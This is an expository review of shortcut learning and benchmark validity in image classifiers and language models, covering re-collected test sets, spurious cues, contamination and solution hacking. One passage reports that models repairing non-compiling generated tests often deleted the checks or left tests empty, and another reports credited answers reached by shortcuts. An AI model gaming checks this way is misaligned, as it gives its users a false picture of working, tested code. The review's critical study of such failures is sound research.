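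Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, found that images contain clues to their subject that people cannot see. Cameras and image software leave slight traces in the pixels that depend on the lens, exposure and JPEG compression. In LAION, pictures with captions about football tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, and pictures of birds differ from pictures of kitchens in exposure time. A network that learns to detect the traces of a long focal length therefore has a slight clue that a picture shows football.

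In ImageNet, the link between class and JPEG settings is weak. Stojnić and colleagues measured the association on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect) and found 0.047 for the usual version with 1,000 classes and 0.067 for a larger version with about 21,000. Networks trained on the larger version were more sensitive to compression, but the two versions differ in many other ways, so this comparison on its own is weak evidence that the stronger association caused the difference.

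The researchers therefore controlled the link themselves. They assigned one of 22 compression settings to each ImageNet class and recompressed all the training images. A chosen share of each class got the assigned setting, and the rest got one at random. To measure a trained network's sensitivity to compression, they classified each test image by finding the reference images that the network represented most similarly. In one condition, reference images of the right class had the same compression as the test image and all others had a different one. In the other, they reversed this. A network that ignored compression would be equally accurate in both.

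The gap between the two conditions grew as the planted link got stronger. When the link was strong, the network classified ordinary photographs less accurately but did better on test images that carried the same link. It also became more sensitive to unplanted traces, such as those left by resizing. Apparently it had learned to respond to faint traces in general, not just the one that helped.

The strong planted links were much stronger than the natural one for JPEG compression, and the weak ones caused no noticeable loss of accuracy. The experiment therefore shows that the mechanism exists, but not that it does much harm in ordinary training. In an incidental result, networks trained on artificially generated pictures had an accuracy gap of 2.0 points for compression and 6.1 for resizing, which Stojnić and colleagues describe as comparable to ordinary ImageNet training. So even a test designed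 to expose the dependence changes accuracy by only a few points.

The natural links between topic and camera settings are stronger, at least in LAION. The researchers drew three sets of 6.4 million images from it, with associations between topic and camera settings of 0.396, 0.255 (LAION's natural level) and 0.166. Networks trained on the set with the strongest association were the most sensitive to camera type and the worst at recognising objects, while those trained on the set with the weakest association recognised objects best.

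Adding colour changes, blur and greyscale conversion to ImageNet training made a network less sensitive to these camera traces and raised its accuracy on sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%. Colour distortion and blur also shifted Hermann and colleagues' networks from texture towards shape, so the gain on sketches may have come from either change, or both.

### The hospital as a cue

Networks trained on medical images can rely heavily on faint cues as shortcuts. In 2018, Zech and colleagues reported that a network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays could also identify the hospital each X-ray came from, and that it did worse on X-rays from other hospitals. In 2021, DeGrave and colleagues reported the same kind of failure for COVID-19.

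Recognising the hospital can help a network predict pneumonia, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that hospital A treats very ill patients and 3,000 of its 10,000 X-rays show pneumonia, while at hospital B only 100 of 10,000 do. A network that recognises only the hospital gives every X-ray from A a higher score than every X-ray from B. Medical researchers often report the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, counting ties as half. For this network, the chance is 78% on the combined data, but 50% within either hospital or at a third one.

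An ordinary test set drawn from hospitals A and B would not reveal the problem, however many X-rays it contained. Testing the network on each hospital's X-rays separately would reveal it in this example. But a network that combined the hospital cue with real signs of disease would score above 50% on each and just look mediocre.

The best figures on how accuracy changes at a new hospital come from Camelyon17, the benchmark of tumour tissue on which generative classifiers did comparatively well. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained many networks on images from some hospitals and tested them on images from another. The new hospital differed mainly in how its laboratory stained and scanned the tissue. Among networks with 95% accuracy on new images from the original hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95%.

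The ordinary test score thus gave almost no indication of how well a network would do at the new hospital. The variation remained when the researchers averaged each model over ten training runs. Strong random alterations of the training images reduced it considerably but did not remove it. Delzer and Bender's uncorrected tissue network failed similarly in 2026, with high validation accuracy but very low accuracy in the worst group.

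### New test sets for old benchmarks

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, trying to change nothing except the individual images. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 new images from the larger collection that its makers had used, matched the search keywords, and had two graduate students follow the original labelling instructions. For ImageNet, they downloaded photographs uploaded to Flickr in roughly the same years as the originals, then paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to pick out the ones that showed each class. The resulting test set, ImageNet-V2, has 10,000 photographs.

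Every network did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

| Model | Original test set | New test set | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: best network in 2019 | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 points |
| CIFAR-10: 15-layer VGG network | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 points |
| CIFAR-10: random features (not a deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 points |
| ImageNet: best network in 2019 | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 points |
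| ImageNet: ResNet with 152 layers | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 points |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 points |

To sort out possible causes, Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts. Let $S$ be the original test set and $D$ the source it came from, and let $S'$ and $D'$ be the new ones. Then

$$A_S-A_{S'}=\underbrace{(A_S-A_D)}_{\text{tuning to the old test}}+\underbrace{(A_D-A_{D'})}_{\text{change of source}}+\underbrace{(A_{D'}-A_{S'})}_{\text{chance}},$$

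where $A$ is a network's accuracy. Chance is too small to explain drops of this size.

Many researchers expected the cause to be tuning to the old test set. For about ten years, the field had kept the designs that scored well on the same test images and dropped the rest. Although nobody trained on those images, this selection meant that the published networks were no longer independent of them.

### Why the rankings count against tuning

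If repeated use of the test set had produced the high scores, later networks should have lost the most accuracy on new images. They came after more rounds of selection, so a larger part of their advantage would be specific to the original test images. On the new images, the gap between older and later networks would then narrow and the ranking would change.

Almost nothing of the kind happened. The best networks on the old images were nearly always the best on the new ones. The relation was close to a straight line:

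$$\text{CIFAR-10: } A_{\text{new}}=1.69\,A_{\text{old}}-72.7, \qquad \text{ImageNet: } A_{\text{new}}=1.11\,A_{\text{old}}-20.2,$$

with accuracies in per cent. A slope above 1 means that each point gained on the old images brought more than a point on the new ones. Heavy tuning would have produced a slope below 1.

A rough calculation suggests why tuning inflated scores so little. Suppose someone tries 100 versions of a network that all have a true accuracy of 93% and keeps the one that scores best on 10,000 test images. Chance typically moves each score by about a quarter of a percentage point, so the best score will overstate the network's accuracy by about 0.6 points. That is far less than the drops Recht and colleagues found. Deliberate use of the test set could inflate scores more, but researchers mostly compared a limited range of similar networks.

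Recht and colleagues acknowledge one gap in this argument. Tuning might have raised every network's score, old and new, by about the same amount, which would leave the ranking and the slope unchanged. Ruling this out would require a second test set drawn from the original source at the same time as the first and then kept hidden, and they knew of none for either benchmark.

### How the choice of images affected the scores

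Recht and colleagues attributed the drop in accuracy to the change of source, and showed that a small change is enough to cause one. They measured each photograph's selection frequency, the share of Mechanical Turk workers who had picked it as an example of its class, and built three test sets from the same pool of photographs. In the standard version, selection frequencies matched those of the original ImageNet test images, and accuracy was on average 11.8 points lower than on the original test set. Accuracy was 3.2 points lower when they required a frequency of at least 0.7, and 2.1 points higher when they took the photographs that workers had picked most often.

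The labels were correct in all three sets, yet accuracy varied by 14 points between them. Accuracy varied about as much among all the tested convolutional networks designed after AlexNet.

Accuracy depends so heavily on selection frequency that an error in measuring that frequency could by itself produce a drop. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found such an error. With only about ten workers per photograph, the measured frequency is a noisy estimate of the true one, and matching photographs from two different pools does not cancel out the noise.

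For example, suppose that clear photographs have a true frequency of 0.9 and unclear ones 0.6. Suppose also that 80% of ImageNet's photographs are clear, because its makers had already filtered them, but only 20% of new photographs from Flickr are. If 8 of 10 workers picked a photograph from ImageNet, Bayes' rule gives an 86% chance that it is clear and an expected true frequency of 0.86. For a photograph from Flickr that 8 of 10 workers picked, the chance is only 29% and the expected true frequency is 0.69. Both photographs have an observed frequency of 0.8, but the one from Flickr is usually less clear.

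To check this, Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each photograph. The average frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNet-V2, although the earlier measurements had been slightly higher for the new images. They also rebuilt the new test set from the earlier data, using five workers' answers per photograph instead of ten. The extra noise widened the accuracy gap from 12 to 14 points, as expected under their account.

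They then estimated what accuracy would have been if the true frequencies had matched. Using the new measurements reduced the drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Because forty answers still give a noisy estimate, they corrected for the noise with a statistical model, which left a drop of 3.6 points, give or take 1.5. About 8 of the original 11.7 points therefore came from choosing less recognisable photographs. Differences between workers, which the model leaves out, might account for some of the rest.

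The correction also lowered the slope of the ImageNet line from 1.13 to 1.01 (± 0.09). The results therefore no longer show that gains on the original test set came with larger gains on the new images. The evidence against strong tuning to the original test set is weaker but still stands, since the slope is not clearly below 1. Engstrom and colleagues studied only ImageNet, so their figures do not explain the drop on CIFAR-10.

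### A nearly straight line

Miller and colleagues looked for the same relation in other settings. They trained more than 3,000 models, from logistic regression to vision transformers, and compared each model's accuracy on test data from its training distribution with its accuracy on shifted data. When each model is plotted as a point, an $R^2$ of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a line.

| Home test set | Shifted test set | $R^2$ |
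|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a further re-collection | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Worst region, 2016–2018 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained networks | Cameras in new places | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, networks trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the new test set followed the same linear trend with accuracy on the original one for networks that differed in size, length of training or number of training images, and even for logistic regression.

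The lines are straightest when one converts each accuracy $A$ to $\Phi^{-1}(A)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probit scale stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, where a point is harder to gain. Recht and colleagues gave a simple account of why it works. Suppose that every image has a difficulty $\tau$ and every model a skill $s$, and that the model is right with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$. If the difficulties in a test set have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the model's accuracy is

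$$A=\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

If a new test set is harder on average but has the same spread of difficulty, every model's accuracy falls by the same amount on the probit scale. The published figures fit this closely. For the seven CIFAR-10 models that Recht and colleagues list in their main results, accuracy drops by 0.42 to 0.47 on this scale, although the drops range from 2.9 to 12.5 percentage points. For the eight ImageNet models, the probit drops range from 0.31 to 0.36.

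The steep slope on CIFAR-10 therefore comes largely from measuring accuracy in percentage points. The best network lost the fewest points, but its error rate almost tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the weakest model's almost doubled. On the probit scale, accuracy on the new images fell by about the same amount for better and weaker models, whereas tuning should have given the later models larger drops on this scale too.

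The difficulty model only describes the pattern. Recht and colleagues did not offer it as the true explanation, and it does not identify what makes an image difficult.

### When the line breaks

Miller and colleagues worked out a case in which one can see why a line appears and what breaks it. They used two round clouds of points, like those of Schmidt and colleagues, centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$ in $d$ dimensions with a spread of $\sigma$. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ has the probit accuracy

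$$\Phi^{-1}(A)=\frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

The shift shrinks the distance between the clouds by a factor $\alpha$, multiplies the spread by $\gamma$, and moves the centres by $\beta$ in a random direction $\Delta$. The new accuracy is then

$$\Phi^{-1}(A')=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(A)+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

The first term is the same straight line for every classifier. The second term depends on the classifier, but in high dimensions a random direction is nearly orthogonal to $\theta$, so the term is only about $1/\sqrt d$. The same cancellation makes random noise much less harmful than an attack.

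An attacker picks $\Delta$ to match $\theta$. The second term is then large and differs between classifiers, so ordinary accuracy no longer predicts accuracy under attack. A natural shift can have a similar effect if it happens to change a feature that only some models rely on. This could explain the scatter on Camelyon17, where some networks may have relied on stain colour far more than others with the same score.

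How the noise varies across pixels also matters. When Miller and colleagues added ordinary random noise to the CIFAR-10 test images, $R^2$ was only 0.44. When the noise varied across pixels in the same way as the images, $R^2$ rose to 0.93, as their theory predicted.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy training data, combined with many features irrelevant to the task, can even reverse the relation, so that the models most accurate on the original distribution are the least accurate on shifted data. They proved a lower bound on the error of a linear classifier under these conditions and observed the reversal in artificial and real datasets. Spurious features can contribute to the reversal by crowding out the more complicated features the task requires.

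A straight line shows that the models in a group respond to a shift in much the same way, but it doesn't guarantee that they are robust to it. If they all use the same spurious feature to the same extent, they can all lose accuracy and still lie on a line.

### CLIP and the meaning of robustness

CLIP is a model that OpenAI trained on images paired with captions from the web. It can classify images without further training by comparing each image with a written description of every class. Its reputation for robustness rests on the claim that it loses less accuracy on shifted test sets than ordinary networks with the same accuracy on the original test set, which puts it above the line fitted to those networks.

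Miller and colleagues tested two CLIP models on CIFAR-10 and its re-collection CIFAR-10.2. Both models were only slightly above the line relating accuracy on the two test sets. ImageNet networks that had not been trained on CIFAR-10 were further above it when the researchers restricted their predictions to the CIFAR-10 classes. Learning from captions is therefore not necessary for this kind of robustness. Part of the advantage may come from not having trained on CIFAR-10, since that training can raise accuracy on CIFAR-10's own test set more than on CIFAR-10.2.

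Further training on CIFAR-10 removed the advantage. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on CIFAR-10 were more accurate on both test sets, but they returned to the usual line. On the wildlife camera images, however, pretrained networks followed a separate line even after further training. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's variety of viewpoints might have helped with cameras in new places, but they did not test this.

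A model's score on a new test set also depends on how closely the test images resemble its training data. Recht and colleagues followed ImageNet's original instructions to workers, which excluded drawings and paintings, so a test set of sketches is a large shift for a network trained on ImageNet. Web collections such as CC and DataComp contain many digital graphics with flat colours and outlines. A model trained on similar material could therefore score higher on sketches because they resemble its training images, rather than because it has a better grasp of the objects.

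Stojnić and colleagues found that CLIP-type models were also among the most sensitive to traces left by cameras and image compression, which CLIP's usual tests do not vary. They trained an extra layer to suppress these traces in several models' output and tested the result on corrupted photographs, artistic renditions and sketches. Accuracy often improved, most of all for the models that had been most sensitive. It sometimes fell with DINOv2, which was trained without labels or captions and had been less sensitive.

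### Four explanations and their predictions

When accuracy falls on new images, the network may have profited from tuning to the old test, or its training data may have been biased. The new images may simply be harder, or the network may lack the concept that people use. In their pure forms, these explanations make different predictions for a re-collected test set:

| Explanation | Later, more heavily tuned networks | Networks never trained or tuned on the benchmark | People |
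|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning to the old test | Drop more than earlier ones | No drop | No drop |
| Biased training data | Drop about as much as earlier ones | Little or no drop | No drop |
| Images that are harder for everyone | Drop about as much as earlier ones | Drop as well | Drop as well |
| Missing concepts | Drop if the new images weaken the surface cues | Drop if they rely on the same cues | No drop |

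For CIFAR-10, there is some evidence in all three columns. Accuracy did not fall more on the new test images for later networks than for earlier ones. ImageNet networks that had never trained on CIFAR-10 also did worse on the new images than on the originals, but their accuracy fell less than that of networks trained on CIFAR-10. People did about equally well on both sets, even when Recht and colleagues tested them on the images that were most difficult for the networks.

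No single row explains all of these results. The smaller loss of accuracy among ImageNet networks suggests that biased training data is one cause. Their remaining loss must have another cause, which is probably not that the new images are harder for everyone, since people had no trouble with them. The images are harder for networks in particular. This could be because the networks lack some concepts, or because they have learned the concepts but apply them less reliably than people do to small, blurry or unusually posed objects.

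Bias in the training data can also leave a network without part of a concept. If Caltech-101 shows cars from the side, a classifier trained on it may learn to recognise cars very well from the side but not from the front. It is partly a matter of wording whether we say the classifier lacks the concept of a car or has seen only part of what the concept covers. In either case, the remedy would be to train it on more varied photographs.

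Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small, deliberate changes to its input, did not prevent this kind of drop on ordinary new photographs. Recht and colleagues tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of the kind that Mądry and colleagues developed, and it lay almost exactly on the same line as the other networks.

Recht and colleagues tried to keep everything about the images in their re-collected tests the same as in the originals, including any surface statistics the networks may have been using. The tests are therefore a mild challenge, and high accuracy on them is compatible with Jo and Bengio's hypothesis.

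## Altered questions and checked solutions in language-model benchmarks

Language-model benchmarks also contain spurious features, like the water background that an image classifier can use to identify a waterbird. Researchers look for these features by hiding part of a question, changing details that should not affect the answer, or writing new questions on the same material. They can also read the steps that a language model writes out before its answer, which image classifiers do not provide.

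### Answering from half the question

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). Doing this properly requires the premise. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. On SNLI, a large dataset for the task, it was right 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common answer. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a more varied dataset, it was right 53.9% and 52.3% of the time.

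The clues came from the habits of the paid workers who wrote one hypothesis of each kind for every premise. For a contradiction, they often used a word like "nobody". For a neutral hypothesis, they added a purpose, such as "to catch a stick", and for an entailment, they chose a more general word, such as "animal" for "dog". The word "cat" was also a sign of contradiction, probably because so many premises described pictures of dogs.

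Gururangan and colleagues then divided the SNLI test set into easy items, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard items, which it got wrong. The best of three models that read both sentences scored 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models rely heavily on the clues. The drop suggests some reliance, but the 72.7% limits how much. A model that had learned only the same clues would have scored close to zero on the hard items, because the hypothesis-only classifier got all of them wrong.

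A low score from a model given half the input can also be ambiguous. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced a dataset collected in three rounds. In rounds two and three, a model given both sentences scored 43.3% and 43.0%, while one given only the hypothesis scored 42.6% and 41.5%. Either the training data were poor or the questions were too difficult. The same training data gave about 86% on MultiNLI, so the paper attributes the low scores to difficulty. Scores on such a test can't distinguish a model that compares the sentences unsuccessfully from one that ignores the premise.

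### Rules of word overlap

A model can also read both sentences and compare them by a bad rule. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test set called HANS around three such rules:

| Rule | A case where the rule fails |
|---|---|
| A hypothesis made only of words from the premise is true | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so "The doctor paid the actor" |
| Any unbroken run of words in the premise is true | "The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced" |
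| Any complete clause or phrase in the premise is true | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept" |

These rules work well on ordinary data. In MultiNLI's training set, 2,158 examples support the first rule and 261 contradict it. McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 sentence pairs from templates, and a rule gives the wrong answer for half of them. They tested four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, one of the best language models of the time. All four were almost always right where the rules work, but their accuracy was mostly below 10% where the rules fail, compared with 50% for guessing.

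Near-zero accuracy is stronger evidence of a shortcut than accuracy near 50% would have been, because guessing would be right about half the time, whereas a model is nearly always wrong only if it consistently applies a wrong rule. BERT's results were less uniform than those of the other models. It correctly rejected 39% of inferences like the one from "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" to "The actor saw the doctor", but none in which the subject and object had swapped places.

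Earlier work had shown that BERT can distinguish subjects from objects, so it probably had the information it needed here, but its training data rarely required it. Adding HANS-like examples to the training data made the failures less severe. As with Jo and Bengio's filtered images, this leaves open whether the models learned the intended rule or only some exceptions to the old one.

*Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (2026) examined classifiers that look for faulty arguments, such as bad appeals to nature. Most types of argument have sound uses as well as faulty ones, but in four benchmarks at most a few per cent of the sound arguments were of the type in question. A classifier that only recognised the type would therefore raise few false alarms. When the classifiers were given arguments of another type, they gave that type's label 85.9% of the time. The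 paper concludes that they had learned to recognise the type of argument, not whether someone had used it correctly.

### Training on the test set

Researchers now commonly check benchmarks that ask questions about pictures by running a blind test, in which they withhold the picture and count how many questions the model still answers correctly. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, point out that this finds only what a model can already guess and misses regularities in the benchmark that a model could learn. For example, in VSI-Bench, which asks about rooms filmed on video, more than half of the counting questions have the answer "2". In the depth questions of CV-Bench, books are the nearer object in 60 of 64 cases.

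To find such patterns, Brown and colleagues divided a benchmark's questions into five parts. They trained a text-only model on the questions and answers in four parts, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every question. Then they subtracted the score the same model got without this training. The difference measures what the model learned from patterns in the benchmark, rather than what it already knew.

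| Benchmark | Text-only model, untrained | Text-only model, trained on the other parts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar (chosen to require pictures) | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

A blind test and a test after training can give different results. On MMMU, whose questions require a lot of specialist knowledge, training added almost nothing to the text model's score, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the picture, presumably using knowledge it already had. On the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, the untrained text model scored 25.5, about the same as on MMStar, so a blind test alone would have made the two benchmarks look equally sound. After training, its score rose by 13.6 points on VSI-Bench and 5.4 on MMStar.

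The text-only model trains on correct answers from the test itself, which a model under test should not see. But a model can learn the same regularities from other questions made with the same templates. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 such questions, and its score on VSI-Bench rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. The model could therefore have gained most of the improvement without learning anything about what the videos showed.

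They then removed the 54% of questions that were easiest to guess from answer statistics. The trained model had scored 12.4 points higher with video than without it, and this gap grew to 16.7 points after the removal. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4 points on average. The harder-to-guess questions depend more on the video, though the model still scores 32.0 on them without it.

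### New numbers and irrelevant clauses

Researchers can also change details of a question that should make no difference. *GSM-Symbolic*, a 2024 paper by Mirzadeh and colleagues, did this with GSM8K, a popular set of school maths word problems. They turned 100 problems into templates and filled in new names and numbers, producing 50 versions of each. Models' scores varied between versions and generally fell when the numbers changed. When the researchers added a clause that sounded relevant but wasn't, scores fell by up to 65%.

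A question in this style might say that a baker made 40 loaves on Monday and 30 on Tuesday, mention that five of Tuesday's loaves were small, and ask how many she made in total. A model that answers 65 instead of 70 has subtracted the five small loaves. Nearly every number matters in ordinary school problems, so using every number is a shortcut that usually works. But people might also wonder why the question mentions small loaves, and only a comparison with people on the same questions could show how much of the drop in accuracy is specific to models.

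The variation between versions is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a model has exactly a 90% chance of answering each question correctly. Its score on 100 questions then has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times 0.1}{100}}=0.03,$$

or three percentage points. Among 50 such sets, the best and worst scores would typically differ by about 13 points even if the model paid no attention to names or numbers. A fall in the average is better evidence, but new numbers can make the arithmetic harder, just as 47 × 86 is harder than 4 × 8. A model that understands the problem and sometimes multiplies wrongly would then lose accuracy too. The test with irrelevant clauses avoids this difficulty because the required calculation stays the same.

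In *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Huang and colleagues later went beyond surface changes and altered difficult competition problems so that the original method no longer worked. Models trained to reason at length did very well on the original problems but scored more than ten points lower on the altered ones. Such a drop could mean that a model applies a familiar method without checking that it fits. But the altered problems may also be harder, so the result is more difficult to interpret than a drop caused by a changed name.

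### Fresh questions and private code

The test questions may also have been in a model's training data, a problem called contamination. Language models are trained on huge collections of web text, and public benchmarks are on the web with their answers, so a high score can reflect memory. Researchers can check for this directly by writing new questions of the same kind, much as Recht and colleagues did with photographs. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote new problems in the style of GSM8K and found that some families of models scored clearly lower on them, while the leading models of the time showed little sign of a drop.

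Benchmark questions stop being new once they are published, so the full set for SOOHAK, a mathematics benchmark, is being withheld until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems*.

Another way to avoid contamination is to use material that has never been public. *LLMs taking shortcuts in test generation* (Bekmyradov, Puetz and Bartz-Beielstein, 2026) asked four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write software tests for two database programs. The programs were LevelDB, whose code is public and which models have almost certainly trained on, and SAP HANA, whose code is a company secret. The researchers planted small faults in each program and measured the mutation score, the share of these faults that the tests detected.

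Given only the source code, all four models scored 100% on LevelDB, where the original human-written tests scored 52.8%. On SAP HANA, the best model scored 10.3%, or 25.1% when also given the files that the code depends on. Even a deliberately shortened set of human tests scored 30.4%. One generated LevelDB test was nearly a copy of an original. Bekmyradov and colleagues conclude that the models recalled LevelDB and could not reason about SAP HANA.

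Memorisation is surely part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because models that only reproduced the original tests would have scored about 53%, not 100%. The 100% is itself odd, because the tests ran only 63% to 83% of the lines and a test can't detect a fault in a line it never runs. Either all the planted faults must have been in lines the tests reached, or the score must have left out the others. SAP HANA is also harder, as the part under test has more than three times as much code. Missing information explains some of the gap, since every model scored higher when given the extra files. The researchers ran each condition only twice.

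In the same experiment, when a generated test failed to compile, the researchers sent the error message back to the model, up to ten times. On SAP HANA, more and more tests compiled, but often because the model had taken the shortcut of deleting the checks or leaving the test empty. Counting only the tests that compiled would therefore have given a false impression of steady improvement.

### Reinforcement learning on either half of a benchmark

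Contamination should matter most when a model trains on the test questions themselves. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, tried this deliberately. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several solutions to a problem and training makes the ones with correct final answers more likely. One copy of a model trained on a benchmark's training questions and another on its test questions. Both then took the test. The researchers measured the relative gap

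$$\frac{A_{\text{test}}-A_{\text{train}}}{A_{\text{test}}},$$

where $A_{\text{test}}$ is the accuracy of the copy that had trained on the test questions and $A_{\text{train}}$ that of the other. For the larger of their two models, with 7 billion parameters, the results were:

| Benchmark | Before training | Trained on training questions | Trained on test questions | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
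| MATH (competition problems) | 68.8% | 74.8% | 74.4% | −0.5% |
| GSM8K | 88.4% | 91.1% | 91.8% | 0.7% |
| DeepScaler (mathematics) | 35.7% | 44.7% | 42.6% | −5.1% |
| HeadQA (medical examinations) | 52.2% | 75.1% | 75.6% | 0.7% |

Seeing the test questions in advance brought almost no advantage. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the benchmarks no longer measure generalisation. But successful learning would also make the advantage small. If training on one set of problems teaches a skill that works equally well on others from the same source, it should not matter which set the model trained on. The result doesn't show whether the skill extends to problems from a different source, but an ordinary test score doesn't show that either.

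They contrast this with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate given answers. Fine-tuning produced a gap of 35% on MATH. However, the copy fine-tuned on the test questions scored 64.2%, less than the 68.8% the model had scored before any of this training. Fine-tuning had made the model worse at mathematics, so the gap it produced is a doubtful standard for a normal gap.

In one of three stress tests they added, Chen and colleagues trained separate copies of a model on five levels of difficulty. The copy trained on the hardest problems scored 64.0% on them and the copy trained on the easiest scored 52.0%, a difference that an average can hide, since their averages over all levels were only 1.5 points apart. However, each copy was tested at its own level on the problems it had trained on, which may have raised the 64.0% score. The copies that had not seen the hardest problems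 scored between 52.0% and 57.0% on them.

Another stress test measured how far training on a narrow topic carries over. A copy of the model trained on 2,000 similar problems gained 17.5 points on the test problems closest to them and lost 2.5 points on the most distant. Each group had only 80 test problems, so the loss amounts to two problems. The researchers call this a performance inversion and warn that narrow training can do harm, but a loss of two problems is too small to show that. The result does show that the benefit faded with distance.

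The last stress test changed the rules of mathematics. A problem might state that addition comes before multiplication, and the model had to follow that rule. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 41.2%, down from 74.8% on ordinary problems, and the smaller one scored 36.0%, down from 64.2%. In one printed case, the model did not apply the new order of operations. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models recite what they have memorised instead of reasoning from what they are told. Yet both models applied the new rule correctly in more than a third of the problems, and a person who has used the normal order since childhood would sometimes slip too. The researchers ran this test only on the models they had trained, so it can't show that reinforcement learning caused the weakness.

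### Right answers by the wrong route

All these tests judge a model by its final answers, so they can miss faulty reasoning that leads to a right answer. Imran and Bulathwela (2026) give the example of a pupil who works out (−8) − (−5) by saying that 8 minus 5 is 3 and that, because there are negatives, the answer must be −3. The answer is right, but the same rule gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the right answer is 3. Language models also reach right answers through faulty reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a solution in which the model set up a wrong equation, correctly solved it to get −827, and in the next line gave the right answer, 73.

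*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 8.2% and 44.1% of the answers that models got credit for on difficult science questions came from what it calls solution hacking. These figures depend on the paper's definition of a hack, which has three conditions. The shortcut must replace a step that the question is meant to test. It must bypass the ability being tested, not merely differ from the reference solution. Finally, the working must not establish the answer independently.

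Some of their examples clearly meet these conditions. In one, a model had to identify a thallium salt from its metal content of 81%. It recalled thallium sulfate, checked that it fitted, and stopped without calculating the metal content of the other candidates. In another, a model had to find the longest tour through 1,038 points on a circle. It gave a formula as a known result, checked it for 4, 6 and 8 points, and then substituted 1,038.

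Their main example from mathematics is less convincing. The question gives a 32-digit number and asks which six consecutive primes multiply to give it. The model took the sixth root to find their approximate size, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied runs of six consecutive primes until a product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because it replaces the intended derivation with a search. But a number has only one factorisation into primes, so a matching product proves that the answer is right. The solution should therefore pass under the third condition.

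Ren and colleagues used a panel of three language models to apply the conditions to 3,528 solutions. Specialists with doctorates had judged 300 solutions, with one specialist per solution. Ren and colleagues used 180 of these to refine the panel's instructions and choose its final form, and kept the other 120 to test it. The panel's verdicts matched the specialists' 75.4% of the time overall and 64.9% in chemistry. The panel flagged 61.2% of the solutions that the specialists called hacks and 17% of those they called clean.

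The table shows results for some of the models. The last column counts only correct answers that the panel did not flag.

| Model | Correct answers | Share of correct answers flagged as hacks | Correct and not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
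| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5% | 28.8% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

The highest figure comes from GPT-4.1, which Ren and colleagues included as a deliberately weak comparison. The other ten models range from 8.2% to 28.8%. The lowest figure, Gemini's, is not directly comparable with most of the others because no model judged its own solutions. That left Gemini's solutions with only two judges, and both had to object before a solution counted as a hack. For most other models, two objections out of three were enough.

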